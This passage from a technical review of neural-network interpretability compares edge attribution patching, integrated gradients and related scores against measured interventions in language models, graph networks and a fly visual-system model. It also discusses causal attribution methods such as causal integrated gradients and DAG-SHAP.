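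For one prompt, they run the original model and record its attention weights and the divisors in its normalisation layers. The replacement model keeps these numbers fixed and adds a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original. Its output on that prompt is then identical to the original model's. Between any two features, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain, so the edge has an exact value:

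edge = activation of the source feature × total weight of the linear paths to the target feature

The scores of the edges into a feature, plus a constant, add up to the feature's input. Each score is input×gradient in a setting where the gradient is constant.

Suppose a source feature has an activation of 3 and reaches its target only through one attention head. The head gives the source's token a weight of 0.8 and scales the feature's contribution by 0.5. The edge is 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2, so removing the source lowers the target's input by 1.2 if the attention weights stay fixed. In the original model, however, the same feature may be the reason the head attends to that token. If removing it cuts the attention weight from 0.8 to 0.1, the head also passes on less of everything else at that token, and the graph does not include this effect.

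This is a serious gap for IOI. An attribution graph can show that a head copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Mary" instead of "John", which is the central step of the task. The correction terms are a second gap, since they influence later features but are themselves unexplained. The transcoder may also compute the same output as the MLPs in a different way. An edge can therefore be exact for the replacement model but wrong for the original, so Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by changing features in the original model and observing the effects.

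Using features also may not make circuits much more consistent. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, a related technique. These circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

### Computation edges inside a graph network

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) applies EAP and EAP-IG to graph neural networks. It scores edges between individual neurons inside the network, whereas the edge scores in earlier sections applied to connections in the input graph. The network uses the same neurons at every node of the graph, so each edge between neurons gets one score per node, and MINAR averages these scores. The corrupted input keeps the graph's nodes and edges and changes only their features. MINAR then builds the circuit from complete paths between input and output, which avoids the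 disconnected pieces that spoiled some of EAP's circuits in GPT-2 small.

The first test was a two-layer network trained to compute shortest distances with the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which repeatedly checks whether a route through a neighbour is shorter. MINAR found a circuit that uses 10 of the network's 18,240 computation edges, the smallest number possible according to earlier theory. The circuit alone had a test error of 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit from the network raised the error to about 21,871.

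This was an easy test for the scores, because training had pushed unneeded weights towards zero, and ranking the edges by the size of their weights alone also found the circuit.

The second network also had to predict whether a route to each node exists. It labelled every test node correctly, but its 11-edge circuit revealed a shortcut. The network multiplied its internal value for the distance by −0.2927 and added 2.6463, which gives a positive answer only for values below about 9. Unreachable nodes start with a distance of 1,000, so the rule worked on the test graphs. Despite the perfect test accuracy, it could fail on a node reachable only by a very long route.

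On a larger network trained on seven algorithms, EAP and EAP-IG found much better circuits for most tasks than scoring edges by weight size did. The plain gradient with respect to each weight often did better still. This is less surprising given that a weight's gradient is the sender's activation times the gradient at the receiver's input, which are nearly the same quantities that EAP uses.

The EAP formula may also suit graph networks less well. In a language model, the receiver adds the sender's output unchanged. In a graph network, a neuron receives the sender's output multiplied by a weight, and the formula in *MINAR* leaves that weight out. As written, the formula can give a high score to a connection whose weight is close to zero, even though almost nothing passes along it.

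## Edge scores checked against every connection in a fly vision model

According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), measuring the effect of every edge directly is practical for GPT-2 but not for larger models, which have roughly one million edges. A model of the fruit fly's visual system has only 604 adjustable connections. In *FlyHack* (October 2026), Aashish Dhawan of the University of Florida replaced each connection in turn and compared the measured effects with the scores from edge attribution patching (EAP) and integrated gradients. The scores were usually good at finding the most important connections, but they ranked all 604 well only when they were computed for the same replacement that the test used.

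### A network wired like a fly's visual system

The model, flyvis, comes from Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They based it on a connectome, a wiring diagram traced from electron microscope images. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 columns that correspond to the facets of the fly's eye. Each neuron's voltage V changes over time according to

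τ · dV/dt = −V + V₀ + incoming currents

where τ is a time constant and V₀ is the resting voltage. Neuron j sends neuron i the current

α · σ · N · ReLU(Vⱼ)

Here N is the number of synapses from j to i, and σ is +1 if they excite and −1 if they inhibit. Both stay fixed during training. The strength of a single synapse, α, can't be read from the connectome, so the model learns it. All neuron pairs with the same sending and receiving types share one α, which gives the 604 connections. Setting one α to zero silences about 2,500 neuron-to-neuron links on average.

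Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of movement at each point of a scene, in clips from an animated film. A small decoder network turns the activity of some cell types into the estimate. The decoder receives activity from only one moment at a time, so the fly network itself has to detect the motion. They trained 50 versions because the wiring and the task might not determine the unknown strengths.

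Dhawan tested the connections in the ten versions with the lowest recorded error, using two behaviours. The first is the model's response to a striped pattern moving at constant speed. In the second, the stripes also swap black and white at every step. Each swap has the same effect as sliding the pattern by half a period, so the pattern effectively jumps backwards. Dhawan measured how strongly the model's output indicates this backward motion. The second signal was weak, at most about 2% of the first in six of the ten versions.

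### What replaces a connection's current

For each connection, the measured effect is the fraction of the behaviour lost when another current takes the place of the original. Dhawan used three main replacements:

- zero
- a held-out average, taken from six other clips in which the stripes move in different directions
- the current from the other behaviour, copied frame by frame

A fourth replacement, the connection's average current during the same clip, leaked information. Suppose a connection carries an average current of 5 when the stripes move right and 2 when they move left. Replacing the current with its average removes its changes over time, but the average still reveals the direction. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, count a replacement as total removal only if it is statistically independent of the input. A held-out average meets this condition because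 it is the same for every test clip.

The leak also created the false impression that integrated gradients and EAP were especially likely to miss inhibitory connections. With same-clip averages, inhibitory connections made up 56% of the important connections that integrated gradients missed and 63% of those that EAP missed. With held-out averages and matching scores, the shares were 44% and 50%, close to the inhibitory share of all important connections (43–46%).

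Even replacements that remove all information about the input can have different effects. Li and Janson distinguish deleting useful information from "spoofing", in which the new value gives the rest of the network false information. They searched for the constant that did the least damage to GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For the median component, that constant caused only 11% of the damage that zero caused, so most of the damage from zeroing came from spoofing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) adds that replacing a value with an average removes only what varies across the averaged inputs. The held-out average in flyvis therefore keeps whatever the moving stripes in the six clips have in common.

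### Building a score for each replacement

For zeroing, EAP multiplies the connection's strength w by the gradient of the behaviour M with respect to w. This equals the connection's current times the gradient with respect to the current arriving at the receiving neurons, added up over neurons and time steps. If a replacement current r takes over, the behaviour should fall by less, so Dhawan subtracts the estimated contribution of r:

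score = w · ∂M/∂w − r · ∂M/∂x

where x is the incoming current. The result is the usual attribution patching estimate, the gradient times the difference between the actual and replacement currents. In the example below, the gradient is 1 for all three connections.

| Connection | Actual current | Held-out average | Score for zeroing | Score for the held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
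| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 5 | −3 |

Connection A carries the most current and ranks first when connections are zeroed. Its current is nearly the same in the other clips, so replacing it with the held-out average has little effect. The two methods give connection C opposite signs, because zeroing removes 5 units of current while substituting the average adds 3.

Integrated gradients is computed along a path that ends at the trained connection strengths. For zeroing, all 604 strengths rise together from zero. For the other replacements, every connection starts out carrying its replacement current, which fades out as the trained strengths return. Dhawan used 20 steps along this path.

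### Order of effects and the top 20

The table compares each score with the measured effects. The rank correlations cover all 604 connections and are averaged over the ten models and two behaviours. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score picks out the 20 most important connections. It is the probability that a random one of these 20 scores higher than a random one of the other 584, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1.

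| Score built for | Measured effect of | EAP, rank correlation | EAP, AUROC | Integrated gradients, rank correlation | Integrated gradients, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Zero | Held-out average | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Held-out average | Held-out average | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Zero | Other behaviour's current | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
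| Other behaviour's current | Other behaviour's current | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

For held-out averages, rebuilding EAP raised its rank correlation from 0.126 to 0.872, while its AUROC rose only from 0.933 to 0.970. Among connections that ranked in the top 100 by measured effect, the correlation rose from 0.132 to 0.783, so connections with little effect were not the only cause of the low correlation. Sign changes like the one for connection C may partly explain why the two metrics differ, since a connection can have a large effect under both replacements but in opposite directions.

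The small rise in AUROC, from 0.933 to 0.970, also understates the benefit for someone who wants a shortlist. Before the rebuilding, EAP ranked an average of about 39 of the 584 other connections above each member of the true top 20, and afterward it still ranked about 18 above each. EAP's top 20 contained about 10 of the true top 20 before the rebuilding and 13 after it.

Dhawan concludes that the sizes of the scores are meaningful only for the intervention they were built for. The mismatched scores clearly support the warning against relying on those sizes for other interventions, as do Di Mauro and colleagues' experiments on graphs. But a rank correlation ignores sizes, so the correlation of 0.872 does not show that the matched scores have the right sizes.

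Integrated gradients had a lower rank correlation than EAP even when it matched the replacement, probably because its path changes all 604 connections together, while the test changes only one. The matched version's correlation was especially low, at 0.118, on the weak second behaviour when the replacement came from the other behaviour. Weak signals alone cannot explain this, because matched EAP reached 0.762 in the same test.

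EAP's estimates were also much better here than in the small language model that Syed and colleagues tested. The correlation there was about 0.52, although that is a linear correlation and so not strictly comparable. The fly network's design probably helps, because currents add up and a ReLU is the only nonlinear step between neurons, with no softmax or normalisation to distort the estimate. The same connection acts at many time steps, which could cause the double counting seen in graph networks, but EAP's correlation of 0.89 for zeroing suggests this did little harm to the ranking.

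Dhawan repeated every intervention three times and got the same top 20 connections each time, so random variation in the computations is not a serious concern. Whether the results generalise is a bigger concern, because a single author tested one architecture on two similar behaviours, using the ten models that scored best on the training task. Dhawan plans to release the code only on publication.

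### Why the top connections do not make a circuit

Suppose two routes carry the same signal from the eye to the decoder, each through three connections, and either route alone is enough. Removing any one connection leaves the other route intact, so all six have a measured effect of zero. Ranking connections by their individual effects therefore puts these six at the bottom, even though a working circuit needs all three connections of one route.

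Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a similar problem in a tiny network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. Silencing one neuron hardly changed the network's score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. When they silenced many combinations of neurons and averaged each neuron's contribution, the same neuron ranked as the most important.

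Dhawan tested each set of connections in flyvis by zeroing all the others and playing eight clips of moving stripes. A clip counted as a success if the reported direction was within 45° of the full model's, the strength was between half and double the full model's, and the network's activity did not run out of control. The table shows how many of the highest-ranked connections the ten models needed to succeed on at least six clips.

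| Ranking | Median number needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of each connection | 320 | 160–604 |
| Integrated gradients | 320 | 80–604 |
| EAP | 604 | 320–604 |

Even when the effect of each single connection was known exactly, the median model needed more than half of its connections. The set sizes seem to double from 80 to 160 to 320, so slightly smaller sets might also have worked. EAP estimated the effect of zeroing a single connection better than integrated gradients did, but its ranking produced worse circuits.

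Dhawan also tried a greedy search, which adds whichever connection improves the result most. With the other connections set to zero, the search found no successful set of up to 60 connections in any model. With the other connections carrying their average currents from the same clip, it succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But 13 of those 16 sets contained no path from a photoreceptor to the decoder, so they could not have passed on visual input, and the information about the stimulus came from those averages.

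An earlier, less strict version of the test accepted any set of connections that kept more than 80% of the response to one clip. Greedy search then found passing sets of only two to eight connections, but these succeeded on at most two of the eight clips. Some of the sets tested produced over 1,000 times the normal response. The upper limit on response strength avoids this problem, which also affects the circuit performance ratio used for language models.

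A failed greedy search is weak evidence that no small circuit exists, because adding one connection may achieve nothing until a whole route is complete. In a related test, Dhawan looked for sets of connections that preserved the direction preferences of the fly's motion-detecting cells. Adding up to 60 connections, one at a time, to a core of 184 never succeeded. Adding whole cell types succeeded in six of the ten models, and pruning then left only 13 to 31 added connections. In those six models, the one-at-a-time search had therefore missed sets within its 60-connection limit.

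### Different circuits in the 50 models

All 50 models have the same wiring and perform the task similarly well, but they do not all detect motion in the same way. Dhawan silenced the output of the T4 and T5 cells, the first neurons in the fly's visual pathway that respond to motion in a particular direction. After this, 40 models got at most two of the eight clips right, while two models still got at least six right. The decoder takes input directly from these cells, so losing that input may partly explain the errors.

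The direction-preference test does not use the decoder. A model passes if at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes keep roughly their original preferred direction and at least half their original selectivity. Four of the 50 models passed with only the cell types of the known motion pathways active. A greedy search over cell types found a passing set in 25 models. Mi1 was in all 25 sets, but the other cell types varied. The test puts no upper limit on the response, and when Dhawan added limits on response strength, only two of the six sets checked still passed.

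Lappalainen and colleagues had already seen such differences in T4c, a subtype that prefers upward motion in real flies. It preferred upward motion in some of their models, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preference in a third group. The three groups had similar average task errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The upward and downward groups also had opposite light and dark preferences in two cell types that inhibit T4. A connection's attribution in one model may therefore be a poor guide to its role in another model with the same wiring.

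The upward group had the lowest error, but task error may not be a reliable way to choose the most realistic model. In *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026) retrained such models and found that the group with the lowest error did not reliably match recordings from real flies. Small changes in performance could reorder the groups.

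Recordings may be a better way to choose between models. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) shows that wiring often leaves a network's activity undetermined, but that recordings from a small subset of its neurons can resolve this. In flyvis, selecting the models with the correct T4c preference also selects the correct light and dark preferences in the two inhibitory cell types. However, even complete knowledge of a network may not identify a unique circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) found that several different circuits can reproduce the same network's behaviour perfectly.

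## Whether attributions reveal causes in the world

People who use attributions in medicine or biology often want to know what to change in the world, such as which gene to switch off or which habit to drop. The tests described so far changed only a network or its input. An attribution can support a claim about the world only with extra assumptions about how the data arose, because networks that make identical predictions can rely on different features.

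### A cause and its effect as two inputs

Suppose a quantity X sets another quantity Z, so that Z = 2X, and a model receives both numbers and computes 3Z. The gradient is 0 for X and 3 for Z.

| Change | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Enter a value of X that is one higher, with Z unchanged | 0 |
| Enter a value of Z that is one higher, with X unchanged | +3 |
| Raise X by one in the world, so that Z rises by 2 | +6 |
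| Raise Z by one in the world by some other means | +3 |

The gradient correctly measures how the prediction changes when the model's inputs change. It does not capture the effect of raising X in the world, because that effect reaches the prediction through a relation outside the model.

Because Z is always 2X, the data cannot determine which feature a model should use. The models 3Z, 6X and X + 2.5Z make the same prediction for every real case. Their gradients with respect to X are 0, 6 and 1, but raising X by 1 in the world raises all three predictions by 6, because Z rises by 2.

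Correlations don't reveal the direction of the effect either. If Z set X instead, predictions would still be 6 higher in cases where X is one higher, but raising X in the world would not change the prediction, 3Z. A feature can also affect the prediction without affecting the outcome, as when a barometer reading changes a rain forecast but not the weather.

### What the disagreement is about

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum distinguish the real features from the numbers fed to the algorithm, and they regard changing one of those numbers as itself an intervention on the model. On their view, X should score 0 in the example. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) also treat the network as a causal model in *Neural Network Attributions*, and they average its output over interventions. X scores 0 here too, because the average output is the same whatever value is entered for X.

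Both positions concern interventions on the model, and both average over the values of other features. Such an average can hide an effect that is present in every case. Suppose the model computes ab, and b is 1 half the time and −1 the other half. Raising a by 1 moves every output up or down by 1, but the average change is zero.

Sarpong and Commey define a causal effect as the result of an external intervention on a feature, and call gradient scores associational unless certain assumptions about the data hold. They are right about X in the world, since its gradient is 0 and its effect is 6. But they also call replacing features in the model's input with reference values a "hard intervention", which is close to Janzing and colleagues' view. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether the intervention happens in the model or in the world.

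Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation should credit a feature that the model ignores. This matters most for methods that remove a feature by averaging over its possible values. If X = 1 is known and Z is missing, averaging over all values of Z, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, gives X no credit, while averaging only over the values of Z that occur with X = 1 gives X credit for the 6. Sarpong and Commey note that the two averages agree only when the features are independent.

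It can be useful to know which inputs a model uses, or how those inputs affect each other in the world. Suppose a model predicts life expectancy from lung capacity and ignores a second input, smoking. An engineer looking for a bug needs to know that the model ignores smoking, but a smoker needs to know that smoking lowers lung capacity.

### Integrated gradients with a causal graph

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for answering questions like the smoker's. The user must supply a causal graph, in which arrows lead from causes (parents) to effects (children) and never form a loop. The method then has four steps.

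1. For each feature with parents, train a surrogate, a small model that predicts the feature from its parents.
2. Move from the reference input to the actual input in a straight line, as in ordinary integrated gradients.
3. At each point, split each feature's movement into the part that its parents predict and a remainder.
4. Credit the feature with the remainder (its direct effect) and credit its parents with the predicted part (their indirect effect).

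In symbols, the attribution of feature i is

Rᵢ = ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ · dhᵢ/dα dα + Σⱼ ∫ ∂F/∂xⱼ · ∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ · dxᵢ/dα dα

where F is the model, hᵢ is the remainder, and sⱼ is the surrogate for child j. Michiels and colleagues describe this as routing the path along the causal graph. The network still receives exactly the same inputs as in ordinary integrated gradients, however, and only the division of the credit changes.

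Now suppose that Z is 2X plus a term that doesn't depend on X. If X = 1 and Z = 3, that term is 1 and the prediction, 3Z, is 9. With a reference of zero, the scores are as follows.

| | X | Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary integrated gradients | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Causal version, direct effect | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Causal version, effect through Z | 6 | – | 6 |
| Causal version, total | 6 | 3 | 9 |

This formula passes credit back along only one arrow. If W sets X, X sets Z, and the model uses only Z, then X gets credit and W gets none. A longer formula passes credit back along two arrows, but the published code goes no further, so a cause three arrows away from the features the model uses still gets no credit.

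### What the guarantees require

Integrated gradients satisfies several axioms, and the causal version keeps some of them only under conditions.

| Property | Condition in the causal version |
|---|---|
| Attributions sum to the change in output | Any differentiable surrogate |
| Networks with the same function get the same scores | Both use the same graph and surrogates |
| The scores of a sum of models are the sums of their scores | The models share a graph and surrogates |
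| Features with identical roles get equal scores | They also have the same parents and children, and interchangeable surrogates |
| If only one feature changes and the output changes, that feature gets a nonzero score | Proved only for the direct effect |
| Features that the model ignores get zero | Does not hold, by design |

The sum is correct even if the graph is wrong, so checking it says nothing about whether the causes are right.

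A small example shows why one guarantee covers only the direct effect. Suppose the model computes 2X − Z, and X rises from 0 to 1 while Z stays at 0, so the output rises by 2. X has a direct effect of 2, but the graph implies that X should also have raised Z by 2, which gives X an indirect effect of −2 and a total effect of 0. Z therefore gets credit for the whole increase, even though its value didn't change. This makes sense causally, because something other than X must have held Z down, but it would surprise anyone who expected the score to describe the model.

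### Synthetic data and gene regulation

The first experiment used simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features and a known causal graph. Michiels and colleagues trained a linear model and compared each method's ranking of the features with the true effects of setting each feature in the simulation. For root features, which have no parents, causal integrated gradients came close to a perfect rank correlation. Causal Shapley values, which also use the graph, scored slightly lower, and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. Causal integrated gradients ran in minutes, while the Shapley methods took hours.

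The main test gave the method the true relations between features, but a version that learned them from data did almost as well. The graphs had a maximum depth of 2, so limiting how far credit propagates had little effect.

Root features are also the most favourable case for the method. Suppose Z is exactly 2X and the model predicts 3Z. Setting X to 1 in the world raises the prediction from 0 to 6, and so does setting Z to 2. The scores have to sum to 6, so they cannot match both effects, and the method assigns all 6 to X. It still outperformed the other methods when the test included all features, but Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that it may undervalue features in the middle of a causal chain.

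The second experiment simulated cells with 2,548 genes, 48 of them transcription factors, which control the activity of other genes. A network learned to predict how far each cell had developed, and the researchers checked whether attributions ranked the transcription factors driving that development above other genes. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100, the method scored 97.8 with the correct graph. The researchers then damaged the part of the graph that contains the driving factors.

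| Share of arrows affected | Arrows removed | Arrows reversed | False arrows added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows do the most harm because they assign credit in the wrong direction. False arrows do little harm, probably because the surrogate learns to ignore them, as Michiels and colleagues suggest. This depends on the true parents still being in the graph, since an unrelated gene adds nothing to the prediction once those parents are known.

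A method that moves credit upstream will tend to favour transcription factors in any data set, so part of the high score may come from the graph alone. To address this, the researchers looked at six transitions between cell states, each driven by different factors. The method ranked the right factors highly in all six, while ordinary integrated gradients did so in none. The scores therefore depend on the cell as well as the graph. Comparing the results with a ranking of factors by their number of downstream genes would have helped separate the two contributions.

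Results on real data were more mixed. A network learned to tell whether blood cells had received interferon-β, a protein that triggers antiviral defences. The true graph for these 6,941 genes is unknown, so Michiels and colleagues took one from a curated database and removed 399 arrows to break its loops, although feedback loops are common in gene regulation. The method ranked transcription factors that respond to interferon higher than competing methods did. But only 34–52% of its top ten genes, depending on the cell type, showed a measurable change in activity, compared with 94–100% for ordinary integrated gradients.

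Michiels and colleagues explain this by proposing that regulators can drive a response without changing much themselves. That is plausible, but the test mostly compared responsive factors with ordinary genes, which favours a method that ranks transcription factors highly in general. Switching off the highest-ranked factors in real cells would be a much stronger test, and the researchers present their rankings as candidates for such experiments.

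### Intervening on the arrows

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates inherited influence from a feature's own influence without using gradients. Its method, DAG-SHAP, builds on Shapley values, which are computed by adding features one at a time in many orders and averaging how much each one changes the output. DAG-SHAP adds the arrows of the causal graph instead of the features. Adding an arrow fixes the value passed along it without changing the feature's other arrows, much as edge patching in a language model changes a sender's output for only one receiver. Arrows into a feature must be added before arrows out of it, and a feature's score is the sum of its outgoing arrows' scores.

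When the prediction is 3Z, with X = 1 and Z = 3, the arrow from X to Z adds 6 and the arrow from Z to the prediction adds 3. Causal integrated gradients gives the same scores.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with the function max(X₁, X₂), which returns the larger of two features. X₂ is X₁ plus a part of its own that varies between 0 and 1. At X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, they report attributions of 3/2 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂. A Shapley method that fixes whole features gives 3/4 and 5/4, which they call misleading because X₁ also affects the output through X₂.

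However, their calculation uses two different starting points. The output starts from 0, but X₂'s own part starts from its average of 1/2, and that 1/2 ends up in X₁'s score. Starting everything from 0 gives each feature a score of 1. This seems right, since the output is X₂, which is the sum of X₁ = 1 and an own part of 1. Fixing whole features from the same starting point gives X₁ a score of 1/2 and X₂ a score of 3/2, so DAG-SHAP corrects a real error, but the example doesn't show that X₁ should score higher than X₂.

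The two graph-based methods can disagree when features interact. Suppose the model computes XZ at X = 1 and Z = 3, and the part of Z not caused by X is again 1. Causal integrated gradients attributes 2.5 to X and 0.5 to Z, while DAG-SHAP attributes about 2.33 and 0.67. Both pairs sum to 3, and the causal graph does not determine which is right.

Sun and colleagues make a related point with a model of heart-attack risk. Suppose the average effects of a person's higher body-mass index and shorter sleep add up to 9 percentage points, but the person's predicted risk rises by 11 because the two factors reinforce each other. The average causal effects don't account for the extra 2 points. An attribution method has to divide them between the two factors, and it does so using its own rules rather than anything an experiment could measure.

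### Reading a causal graph from a forecaster

Both of these methods need the graph in advance. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* estimates it from the gradients of a transformer trained to forecast several time series at once. Time order helps, since a later value cannot cause an earlier one.

The theorem states that a past value xⱼ is a direct cause of the next value xᵢ exactly when

E[(∂ log p(xᵢ | past) / ∂xⱼ)²] > 0

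Here p is the true probability of the next value given all the past values. The expression is zero if changing xⱼ never changes that probability while the other past values stay fixed. The result rests on four main assumptions:

- Once the true causes are known, hidden influences do not link the next value to any other past value.
- No variable affects another within the same time step.
- The window of past values reaches back far enough to contain every direct cause.
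- No effects cancel out exactly.

The proof also requires the past values to vary independently enough to fill a region of possible combinations. This excludes Z = 2X, where 3Z and 6X fit the data equally well. If Z had enough separate noise, the two models would make different predictions, which could be checked against the data.

The method averages the absolute AttnLRP scores over many samples and draws arrows from the highest-scoring past values to each variable. The table compares it with two established causal discovery methods on simulated data. The F1 score combines the share of drawn arrows that are real (precision) with the share of real arrows found (recall), and a perfect score is 1.

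| Relations in the data | Transformer | PCMCI | VAR-LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Monotonic curves | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Piecewise linear and monotonic | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Small neural networks, noise added | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Small neural networks, noise mixed in | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The transformer was competitive throughout, and its accuracy generally improved with more data. But an F1 score of 0.40 means most of the arrows it produced were wrong, even in simulations designed to suit the theory.

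The title overstates the transformer's role. The theorem applies to any model that fits the probabilities well, and a simple convolutional network did about as well as the transformer in many settings. On a benchmark based on air-quality, traffic and medical data, the researchers used a one-layer transformer with an added penalty on its gradients. A two-layer network without attention ranked the true connections better than this transformer on two of the three data sets (AUROC of 0.91 against 0.87 for air quality, and 0.87 against 0.72 for the medical data).

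The close agreement between the study's interventions and the gradient scores confirms that the scores describe how the transformer makes its forecasts. It cannot confirm that the arrows show causes in the world, because the interventions changed only the transformer's inputs.

### Hidden common causes

Suppose falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading today and brings rain tomorrow, and the data contain the barometer readings but not the pressure. A good forecasting model will use the readings, so their gradient is not zero and the method draws an arrow from the barometer to the rain. More samples of the same variables would not remove this false arrow, but adding the pressure could, because the readings would then add no new information.

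*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* reports that hidden variables reduced accuracy on linear data.

| Hidden variables | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The paper attributes the decline to false links that the transformer learned, but the rule for drawing arrows can explain all of it. The reported error counts imply that the method always drew 30 arrows, three for each of ten variables. With ten hidden variables, an average of about 13.3 real arrows remained among the observed variables. Even a perfect ranking would have a precision of 13.3/30, or about 0.44, which is what the transformer achieved. The experiment therefore doesn't show how badly hidden common causes distort the gradients. Testing that would require a rule that can draw fewer arrows when fewer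 are real.

Causal integrated gradients is also vulnerable to errors in the graph. When Michiels and colleagues left out one of a feature's two parents, the median error in the indirect effects was 74–79%, compared with about 29% with the complete graph. They expect the influence of a hidden common cause to be counted in a feature's direct effect. Part of it can also be attributed to the wrong parent. If a hidden quantity U sets both X = U and Z = 2U, and the graph wrongly contains an arrow from X to Z, the surrogate learns that Z = 2X. For the model 3Z at X = 1, X then receives a score of 6, although changing X in the world would not change the prediction.
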